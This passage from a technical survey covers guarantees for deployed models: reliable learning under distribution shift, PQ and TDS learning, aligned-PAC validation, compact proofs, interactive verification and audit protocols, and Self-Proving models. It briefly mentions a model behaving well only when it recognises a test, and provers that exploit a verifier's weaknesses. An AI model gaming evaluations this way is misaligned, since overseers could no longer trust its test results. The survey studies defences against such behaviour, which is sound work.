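The same theory covers distribution shift that no attacker causes. Suppose the training inputs fill one ball and the deployment inputs, drawn from D′, fill a second, disjoint ball. For linear separators, the total variation distance and the discrepancy are both 1, so the domain-adaptation bound is vacuous. Yet if every separator that fits the training data puts the whole second ball on the same side, the reliable learner answers every input from D′ correctly.

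To predict how often the learner will answer under D′, Balcan and colleagues define a coefficient Θ. It compares the probability under D′ of the inputs on which nearly correct models disagree with how far those models may be from the truth under D. Given a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, the expected share of inputs answered is at least

1 − Θ·ε − δ.

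For thresholds, models within r of the truth under D disagree on a region of probability 2r. If inputs near the boundary are five times as common under D′ as under D, that region has probability 10r under D′, so Θ is 10. With ε = 0.001, the learner then answers at least a 0.99 − δ fraction of inputs. Calculating Θ requires knowing both distributions, so it is more useful for explaining when reliability carries over than for certifying a particular deployment. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to run their learner efficiently for neural networks.

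### Using unlabelled inputs from deployment

Never being wrong is a severe demand. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a few errors and let the learner see the inputs it will have to classify, without their labels. They write P for the training distribution and Q for the distribution in use, and call the task PQ learning. In the notation used here, the learner returns a model h and a set of inputs that it is willing to answer. For any D, any D′ and any true rule in H, it must achieve

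(share of inputs rejected under D) + (share of inputs answered wrongly under D′) ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The limit on rejections applies under D instead of D′ because rejecting every input in deployment is sometimes the right decision. For example, if every scan in use shows a disease that did not exist when the training data were collected, the learner should reject them all, and a limit under D′ would forbid this. The limit under D still prevents the learner from rejecting everything by default. It also implies that the rejection rate under D′ is at most the rate under D plus the total variation distance between D and D′.

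The interval example shows how unlabelled inputs help. When all the training examples are "no", the true interval must lie in a gap between two neighbouring examples, or beyond the outermost ones. The learner rejects all the new inputs in any gap that contains more than k of them, and answers "no" on the rest. Since the interval lies within one gap, the learner makes at most k errors. The perfectly reliable learner would reject every new input.

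Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class of finite VC dimension:

1. It trains a model h on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. It searches H for another model that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. It rejects all inputs on which the two models disagree, and returns to step 2 until it finds no such model.

This also works against an attacker who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, and then chooses every input in the batch. Such an attacker can find one picture that h gets wrong and fill the batch with copies of it. A learner that fixed its rejection rule in advance could be wrong on the entire batch. Rejectron processes the batch before choosing what to reject, and it rejects the copies if another model in H disagrees with h about the picture. The attacker's inputs need not be small alterations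 of existing ones. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of real explicit images, where spammers evaded filters with conspicuous changes such as a large coloured rectangle.

The drawback is that the learner needs a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter that must answer immediately could run the check daily and flag pictures for later inspection. They also warn that the learner may mostly reject examples from groups of people who are underrepresented in the training data, in which case collecting more varied data is better.

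With n labelled examples and n unlabelled ones, Rejectron achieves an ε of about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Without shift, the rate would be about d/n. For a VC dimension of 100 and 50,000 examples, these rates are 4.5 percent and 0.2 percent. The example network has a VC dimension of at least 100,000, if we ignore rounding, so the formula gives more than 1. Rejectron would then fail visibly, rejecting the whole batch even if nothing had shifted, because step 2 can always find weights that fit the training images and disagree with h on the new ones.

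A variant called URejectron compares unlabelled training inputs with unlabelled new ones, so a developer can combine it with a classifier trained separately. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the simplest version on handwritten letters, training on lower-case letters and testing on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. Most of the letters it rejected were capitals, and accuracy on the rest stayed high. URejectron's guarantee still depends on a class of limited VC dimension, so pairing it with a large network does not avoid the problem above.

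Noise also greatly weakens what a learner can guarantee. If the best model in H errs on a share η of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates sum to less than the order of √η. When η is 1 percent, this limit is around 10 percent, up to a constant factor.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

PQ learning can take too much computing time. Efficient versions rely on solving other learning problems that researchers believe to be hard even for simple classes. Klivans and colleagues therefore propose a coarser decision, in testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The learner receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from D′. It then either rejects the deployment as a whole or accepts and returns a model h, subject to two conditions:

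- *Soundness.* With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, h has an error of at most ε under D′.
- *Completeness.* If the inputs have the same distribution under D′ as under D, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. Soundness has to hold for every D′, including one that an adversary designed. If no model in H has zero error under both distributions, the permitted error becomes a constant times λ, plus ε.

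Checking that D′ equals D before accepting requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input features, even in simple cases. Klivans and colleagues therefore test only the properties of D′ that the learner relies on, which are its low-degree moments, the averages of products of a few input features. The learner estimates these moments from the unlabelled inputs and rejects if any of them differs noticeably from its value under D. Otherwise it fits a low-degree polynomial p to the labelled examples and answers "yes" where p is positive and "no" where it is negative.

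Suppose one feature has a standard Gaussian distribution in training, so its first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3. If the feature in deployment is −1 or +1 with equal probability, those moments are 0, 1, 0 and 1. A test of the first two moments would miss this shift, but a test of all four would detect it. A shift that changes none of the tested moments passes the test, and the proof shows that such a shift does no harm.

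The proof uses the fact that the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average is a weighted sum of moments. If the moments of D and D′ match, two polynomials that are close under D are also close under D′. The true rule f is not a polynomial, so Klivans and colleagues require two low-degree polynomials with a small average squared difference under D, one that never exceeds f and one that never falls below it. Matching moments keep these polynomials close under D′, and f lies between them at every input, so f is close to both under D′ as well.

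The method needs well-behaved training inputs, such as Gaussian inputs or random bit strings. It also needs many moments. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 features, which gives about 4.7 million moments up to degree 2 and 3.7 trillion up to degree 4.

For some classes, a learner can do better than moment matching. To learn a halfspace, a rule that divides Gaussian inputs with a flat boundary, moment matching takes time on the order of d^(1/ε²) or more, where d here is the number of features. Klivans and colleagues reduce this to about d^(log(1/ε)) when the labels contain no errors. If both labels are reasonably common, their learner locates the boundary so precisely that hardly any inputs remain in doubt, then checks that few deployment inputs fall in the doubtful region. This applies Rivest and Sloan's idea to a whole sample. If one label is extremely rare, the learner uses low-degree moments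 to confirm that it is also rare under D′.

For some other classes, TDS learning takes much longer than ordinary learning. Ordinary learning of convex regions under a Gaussian distribution takes time of about 2^√d, but every TDS learner needs about 2^d. Ignoring constants, with 100 features (d = 100), ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and TDS learning about 10³⁰.

### Extension to neural networks

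In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues gave the first efficient TDS learners for classes of neural networks. These networks predict a number, and the loss is the root-mean-square error. If the learner accepts, the error of its model under D′ is at most

(lowest error of any network in the class under D) + λ + ε.

The theorem makes no assumption about the deployment inputs. The training inputs must either be bounded and meet a condition on how heavy the tails of polynomials can be, or have tails that fall off faster than exponentially. The networks' parameters must be bounded, and the labels must be limited in both training and deployment. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind on the labels is necessary, because a few enormous labels in deployment could otherwise make the error arbitrarily large.

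The table gives running times for bounded training inputs. M is the limit on the labels, t is the depth of the network and k is the number of units in its first hidden layer.

| Class of networks | Running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) units | polynomial in d, M and 1/ε |
| A single ReLU unit | polynomial in d and M, times 2^O(1/ε) |
| Sigmoid networks of depth t | polynomial in d and M, times 2^O((log(1/ε))^(t−1)) |
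| Networks of depth t whose units have a Lipschitz constant of 1 | polynomial in d and M, times 2^Õ(k√k·2^(t−1)/ε) |

The first row is practical in principle. The last row includes ordinary ReLU networks, for which the time grows very quickly. With 512 units in the first layer, a depth of 4 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is above 900,000, even without the constants and logarithmic factors that the notation omits.

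The learner avoids listing trillions of moments by using a kernel, a formula that compares two inputs as if each had first been expanded into all the products of its coordinates. From samples of both distributions, the learner builds a short list of features that together can approximate a good network. It then checks on fresh inputs that these features vary and combine in nearly the same way under D and D′.

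"Learning neural networks" can be misleading here, because the learner uses the kernel to fit a polynomial rather than training a network by gradient descent. The theorem guarantees that this polynomial predicts about as well as the best network in the class. The proof needs the returned model to be a combination of the features that the learner has tested, and an existing network is not such a combination. Two networks could give the same answers throughout D and differ completely on inputs from D′ that pass the test, so accepting D′ gives no guarantee for a network that has already been trained.

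A developer could connect the network to the certified model with the surrogate argument of Bazinet and colleagues, by measuring how often the two disagree on fresh unlabelled inputs from D′. The argument applies to yes-or-no answers, so it suits the classifiers of Klivans and colleagues best. For photographs, no known TDS learner produces a certified model nearly accurate enough for this to be useful.

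### Generalising across requirements

All of these methods assume a given goal and address whether success carries over to new inputs. A deployed system can also fail because its developer measured success by the wrong standard. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats this as another generalisation problem. A driving system trained to imitate people may improve its score by predicting routine steering more precisely, while becoming worse at avoiding rare hazards. The intended goal, safe and comfortable driving, is hard to write down as a single loss.

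They represent the goal by many specific requirements, which they call proxies. Each proxy consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution of examples D and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. One proxy could limit the imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another could limit the collision rate in hazardous situations. The proxies themselves come from a distribution T. Aligned-PAC learning seeks a model h that minimises the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement:

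P( average loss of h on D exceeds τ ), for (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

Better imitation cannot make up for excessive collisions, because the model gets no further credit for a requirement it already meets. If T contains only one proxy and the objective is its average loss, the definition reduces to ordinary PAC learning. In general, sample complexity is the total number of examples the learner needs, and proxy complexity is the number of requirements it must see to do well on the rest.

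The main results concern the validation of a finished model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the misalignment gap as the average squared violation over all of T minus the average over the training requirements. To estimate this gap to within ε, a developer needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and the same order of fresh examples. They prove that no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. A simpler method, with explicit constants, needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples to estimate the gap to within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence.

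A pass-or-fail check takes far less data. The developer draws ln(1/δ)·2/ε new requirements and tests the model on ln 2/(2γ²) examples from each, rounding both numbers up. If the model passes every test, then with confidence 1 − δ, the share of all requirements it violates by more than γ is at most ε. For ε = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, this takes 120 requirements with 35 examples each. The zero-failure rule would need only about 60 requirements if each test showed for certain whether the model met the requirement. The rest make up for violations that 35 examples fail to reveal. A good model can still fail the check, because if its true loss on some requirement equals the threshold, chance will often push the measured loss above it.

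Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method, proxy-boosting, which repeatedly trains a model and gives more weight to the requirements that earlier models violated. It assumes that some model in H meets every requirement by a margin, and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights. The system then picks one of the resulting models at random, and the collection meets all the training requirements on average. The theorem's constants are large, so 100 requirements with a guaranteed improvement of 0.1 per round would take 24,355 rounds of training.

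A network that meets its training requirements may still fail unseen ones, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the proxy complexity of learning open. For a finite class, the union bound applies to requirements as it does to images, so the example network would need about 11 billion training requirements for a gap of 0.1, even if the developer knew the network's exact loss on each.

Validation avoids that calculation, but it works only if the unseen requirements come from the same distribution T as the checked ones. A requirement that nobody thought of has probability zero under T, so violating it does not affect the result. Many near-copies of one requirement can also reduce the weight of others that matter more. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, though it might share blind spots with the model under test. The examples for each requirement must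 also represent real use, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass all 120 checks.

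## Proofs about a network and proofs supplied with its answers

Tests like these always leave some chance that the sample was misleading. A proof removes that chance, but the statement to be proved must be precise. Someone could try to prove that a network is right on at least 95 percent of its inputs, that a developer's report of 95 percent accuracy is true, or that one particular answer is right. These statements need different methods, and proving one does not establish the others. For example, a network with 95 percent accuracy can still be wrong about the question a user asks.

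### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

If D has a known formula and a program can compute the right answer to every input, a developer can find a network's population risk by running the network on all possible inputs. The result needs no confidence level, but there are usually far too many inputs to run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for proofs shorter than this exhaustive check by using mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what algorithm a network's weights implement.

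They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to name the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, which determines how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. All 16.8 million possible sequences are equally likely. The trained models all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, and then copies what it attends to into the output, so the model usually names the largest number.

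Each proof consists of a program and a written argument. The program takes the weights of any network of this design and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

The simplest program runs the network on every sequence. A shorter one uses the fact that attention averages the contributions of the numbers. For the sequence 7, 20, 55, 31, the right answer is 55. Gross and colleagues prove that the model gets this sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, such as 7, 7, 55, 31 and 20, 20, 55, 31. The simpler sequences all have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers. Still shorter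 programs consider only two numbers at a time and rely on more of what the researchers had learned about the weights.

| Program | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without the correction for shared values | 2 million | 34.9% |

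The correction in the last row reduces a common source of looseness. Suppose one quantity rises from 0 to 10 as a number y increases, while another falls from 10 to 0, so that their sum is always 10. A program that minimises each separately gets a total of 0, because the two minima occur at different values of y. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this looseness by moving the part that depends on y from one quantity into the other before minimising.

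The researchers tried 102 programs. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and required a better understanding of the model. Among programs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models that matched the researchers' explanation more closely.

The three-number proof shows that the error rate is at most 4.7 percent, nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08 percent. Testing would give a tighter bound. Eight errors on 10,000 random sequences would put the rate below about 0.14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Unlike the test's bound, the proof's bound can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample. A tight proof could also establish failure rates too low to measure by testing, but these proofs are much too loose for that.

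### Errors that nobody can explain

The looseness comes mainly from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. How much attention each number receives depends on a product of four matrices. Nearly all of this product's effect lies along one direction, which has a strength of about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next strongest. A proof can ignore the weaker directions only if it bounds the largest error they could cause.

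Multiplying out the matrices gives a good bound but makes the proof longer. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Similarly, a thousand independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 32 in either direction, but someone who doesn't know how the errors are related must allow for 1,000.

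A deep network would add such errors at every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. They suggest settling for arguments about typical cases, which would produce estimates instead of proofs, as the work on rare outputs does.

Attempts to extend the method have been modest. Gross and colleagues applied it to 604 more models with sequences of various lengths, but all the models had one layer and lacked some components of ordinary transformers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up studies and presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation should yield a tighter bound.

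The example network has over a thousand times as many weights as these transformers. There is also no formal statement of its accuracy to prove, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or a program that computes their correct labels.

### Checking a claim of near-optimal learning

Suppose a client pays a company to train a model, and the delivered model errs on 15 percent of inputs. The client can confirm this error rate with an ordinary test. Finding out whether the company did a good job is much harder, because the best model in the class might err on 14 percent or on 2 percent.

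Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced PAC verification for this problem. A prover, here the company, exchanges messages with a verifier, here the client, who has some data from D but less than learning would require. The protocol must satisfy two conditions for every D:

- *Completeness.* If the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier accepts a model whose error is within ε of the best in H.
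- *Soundness.* Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier accepts a worse model with probability at most δ.

The dishonest prover may have unlimited computing power. A cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program would not meet these conditions, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, because the company may have used skewed data or the training may have gone badly. Verified training runs instead limit how much changes in the data could have altered the result.

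The client needs evidence that no model in the class does much better than the delivered one. Suppose the class consists of threshold rules, which answer "yes" when x is at or above some number a. The company reports that 15 percent of all examples have x below 0.4 and the label "yes", and another 15 percent have x above 0.6 and the label "no". A rule that gets even one example in the first group right must have its threshold below 0.4, so it gets the whole second group wrong. Every threshold rule therefore errs on at least 15 percent of examples, and none does better than the delivered model. The client only has to check the two reported percentages, and about 4,600 examples are enough to confirm, at 95 percent confidence, that neither exceeds the true figure by more than two points.

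A single threshold is easy to learn, so this saves little. The saving is larger for a class whose rules each consist of d thresholds side by side. Learning this class takes a number of examples proportional to d, but a verifier needs only about √d, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, that is about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The company sends a pair of percentages for each threshold, and the client tests whether the whole list fits the data without estimating each entry. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than the definition above because it allows an error of up to twice the best error plus ε.

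A verifier can also use data that is easier to obtain than the prover's. In one protocol, the verifier has only random labelled examples, while the prover can look up the label of any input it chooses. The protocol covers functions built from a limited number of parities, when all inputs are equally likely. The verifier asks the prover to label many inputs, including some whose labels it already knows, without revealing which. It is therefore likely to catch a prover that lies often.

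Goldwasser and colleagues construct classes for which a verifier needs as many examples as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor, so verification does not always save data. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds general tools and protocols for further classes of yes-or-no functions, but these are also very different from neural networks. If the best model in the class has almost no error, verification is easy because an ordinary test of the delivered model is enough. Someone deciding whether to deploy the example network mainly needs its error rate, which the 10,000 held-back images already provide.

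### Auditing a reported accuracy

Labelling those images may be too expensive for an outside auditor, especially if each label needs an expert. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can shift most of the labelling to an untrusted developer.

In a simple protocol that they describe, the auditor draws 10,000 fresh images and sends them to the developer, who runs the network, finds the true labels and marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose the developer marks 9,500 answers as right, but the network got only 9,300 right. Then at least 200 of the marks are false. If the auditor checks 149 of the images at random, the chance of finding no false mark is below 5 percent.

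If all 149 marks are correct, the auditor can conclude with 90 percent confidence that the network's accuracy on D is at least 91.8 percent. This figure allows two percentage points for undetected false marks and 1.2 for sampling error in the 10,000 images. An ordinary test on 149 images would have a margin of 10 points. The auditor has to choose the images after training has ended, and the developer must not change the model during the audit.

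Couteau and colleagues define g as the difference between the inaccuracy the auditor tolerates in a claim and the inaccuracy the auditor must detect. The auditor evaluates on the order of 1/g outputs. An honest developer evaluates on the order of 1/g², which is as many as the auditor would have to evaluate without the developer's help. They prove that no protocol can reduce the auditor's evaluations below the order of 1/g, or the combined total below the order of 1/g².

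The auditor still has to draw about 1/g² inputs, even though most need no label. If a program generates the inputs from random numbers, the two parties can agree on short seeds, and the auditor has to generate only about 1/g inputs. Couteau and colleagues suggest taking the random numbers from a public source such as a lottery, so that neither side can choose convenient inputs. The guarantee then applies to generated inputs, which may differ from real ones.

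Honest people also disagree about labels. If the developer and the auditor differ on 1 percent of images, an honest developer has only a 22 percent chance of passing the 149 checks above. Couteau and colleagues therefore replace the strict comparison with a procedure that tolerates some disagreement. The developer states a total score for the batch, then scores for smaller and smaller parts of it, until one randomly chosen image remains. The auditor scores this image and rejects with a probability equal to the difference between their scores. Repeating the procedure distinguishes honest disagreement from a false total, as long as g is more than twice the average disagreement κ.

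Up to constants, the auditor now needs g/(g − 2κ)² evaluations instead of 1/g. When g = 5 percent, the number rises from 20 to 56 at κ = 1 percent, and the method stops working at κ = 2.5 percent. This could be a limitation for judgements about harmfulness, where reviewers may disagree more than 2.5 percent of the time.

The same protocols can check claims about fairness between groups, calibration or average robustness, because each can be expressed in terms of one or more averages. The protocols use only the network's outputs, so its size and its fit to the training data don't affect the result.

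### Models that prove single answers

A student who asks a language model an algebra question cannot tell from its 90 percent score on algebra tests whether the answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training the model to supply a proof with each answer and using a fixed program to check the proof. They call the result a Self-Proving model.

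The checking program, or verifier, must be sound, meaning that for every input x, every wrong answer y and every prover, it accepts y with probability at most s over the random choices made during the check. It must also be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of the right answer. A trained model will not always manage this, so Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that, on an input drawn from a distribution μ, it produces an answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. A model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s on inputs from μ.

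Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The proof consists of two further whole numbers, here −1 and 3, and the verifier checks that

- 6 divides both 84 and 30;
- (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side of the equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. If the model answers 3, which does divide both numbers, its proof would need integers a and b with 84a + 30b = 3. No such integers exist, because 84a + 30b is always a multiple of 6. The verifier rejects an answer of 12 because 12 does not divide 30. It never accepts a wrong answer, so s is zero.

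Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, using three methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of accepted proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it writes its own proofs, and training makes those the verifier accepts more likely. The third method adds the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the greatest common divisor, to the training examples. They tested each model on 1,000 new pairs.

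| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove answers reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Training with verifier feedback took four million steps, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. The model trained on intermediate steps also proved answers that needed more steps than its training examples showed, so it had learned to do more than copy those steps.

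That model failed to prove 4.0 percent of its answers, and 1.4 percent of all its answers were wrong. About a third of the unproved answers were therefore wrong, and the verifier cannot distinguish these from the correct ones. A user who accepts only proved answers discards 4 percent of all answers and never accepts a wrong one.

### Why the size of the network does not matter

The definition of soundness does not depend on the number of weights. It covers even provers with unlimited computing power that have read the verifier's code. A network that had memorised thousands of wrong divisors would still be unable to prove any of them. The counterpart of the papaya memoriser here is a table of stored proofs. It would almost never contain a proof for a new pair of numbers, but every answer it proved would be right.

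Soundness also requires no assumption about D. If users start asking about unfamiliar numbers, the model may prove fewer answers, but the accepted ones are still right. Only the verifiability, which the developer has to estimate by testing, depends on D. With 960 successes in 1,000 tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 92 percent on the verifiability at 95 percent confidence.

The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues do not rule out this approach, because they concern what one can infer from a training set and a model. A verifier also has a built-in test for right answers, which would immediately detect the unlucky learner in their argument.

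### The need for a checkable specification

For many tasks, nobody can write that test. For example, no program can check a proof that a photograph contains a pedestrian, because "pedestrian" has no formal definition in terms of pixels. Amit and colleagues also note that their methods need a separate model and verifier for each task. The verifier should also need less computing than finding the answer, since otherwise the user could compute the answer without the model. Euclid's algorithm already computes greatest common divisors quickly, so their experiment demonstrates the idea without meeting a practical need.

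Many developers already train language models with automatic checkers, as in the fine-tuning that Zhu and colleagues studied. Amit and colleagues regard this as a form of reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. But a checker that is good enough for training may be unsound, since a program can pass all its unit tests and still be wrong. Other checkers compare answers with known solutions, which users don't have for new problems.

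Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, consider programming tasks described in ordinary language, which are impractical to specify formally. They train a second network on labelled examples to act as the verifier. This extends the approach to many more tasks, but the guarantee then depends on how often the trained verifier is fooled. Bounding that rate is again a generalisation problem, and it is harder here because the prover may search for the verifier's weaknesses.

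A person can also act as the verifier. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves that a series of small checks can limit the chance of accepting a false claim, even when the person sometimes makes mistakes. The guarantee depends on a limit on how often a check passes a false claim, which must be established for each application. For a product of two matrices, a well-known random check exposes a wrong result at least half the time, so five error-free checks leave at most about a 3 percent chance of missing it. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements and a single conflict, one random check finds the conflict only 1 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of finding it would take 299 random checks, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker.

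### Proofs about software

Computer programs often have properties that can be stated formally, and AI has greatly reduced the work of proving them. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with earlier projects that took years of expert work, such as the verification of the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

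The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of random inputs to find crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these tests and every input below 64 megabytes. There are about 2 to the power of 537 million such inputs, far too many to test individually. The proofs show that on each of these inputs the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, provided that the real processor and operating system behave like the RISC-V and Linux models used in the proofs. During the work, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

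An earlier project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, had AI models translate the 1,276 statements of a textbook from the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) and prove each translation correct. The models completed 97 percent of the statements on their own. People then solved six very hard ones in about two working days, and the models finished the rest.

Claude's role here resembles that of the prover in a Self-Proving system. Nobody has to trust the model or bound its error rate, because a proof checker examines what it writes. Users still have to trust the checker and confirm that the proved statement is the one they need, since a proof that a library never crashes, for example, doesn't show that its results are correct.

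These proofs concern ordinary programs, not neural networks. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal worked on both this project and the compact proofs, and making proofs easier to write could help with the written argument in a compact proof. It would not by itself explain why small errors in a network fail to build up, nor would it define a correctly labelled photograph. A developer could prove today that the software running the example network will not crash on any image, but the network could still mislabel every image.
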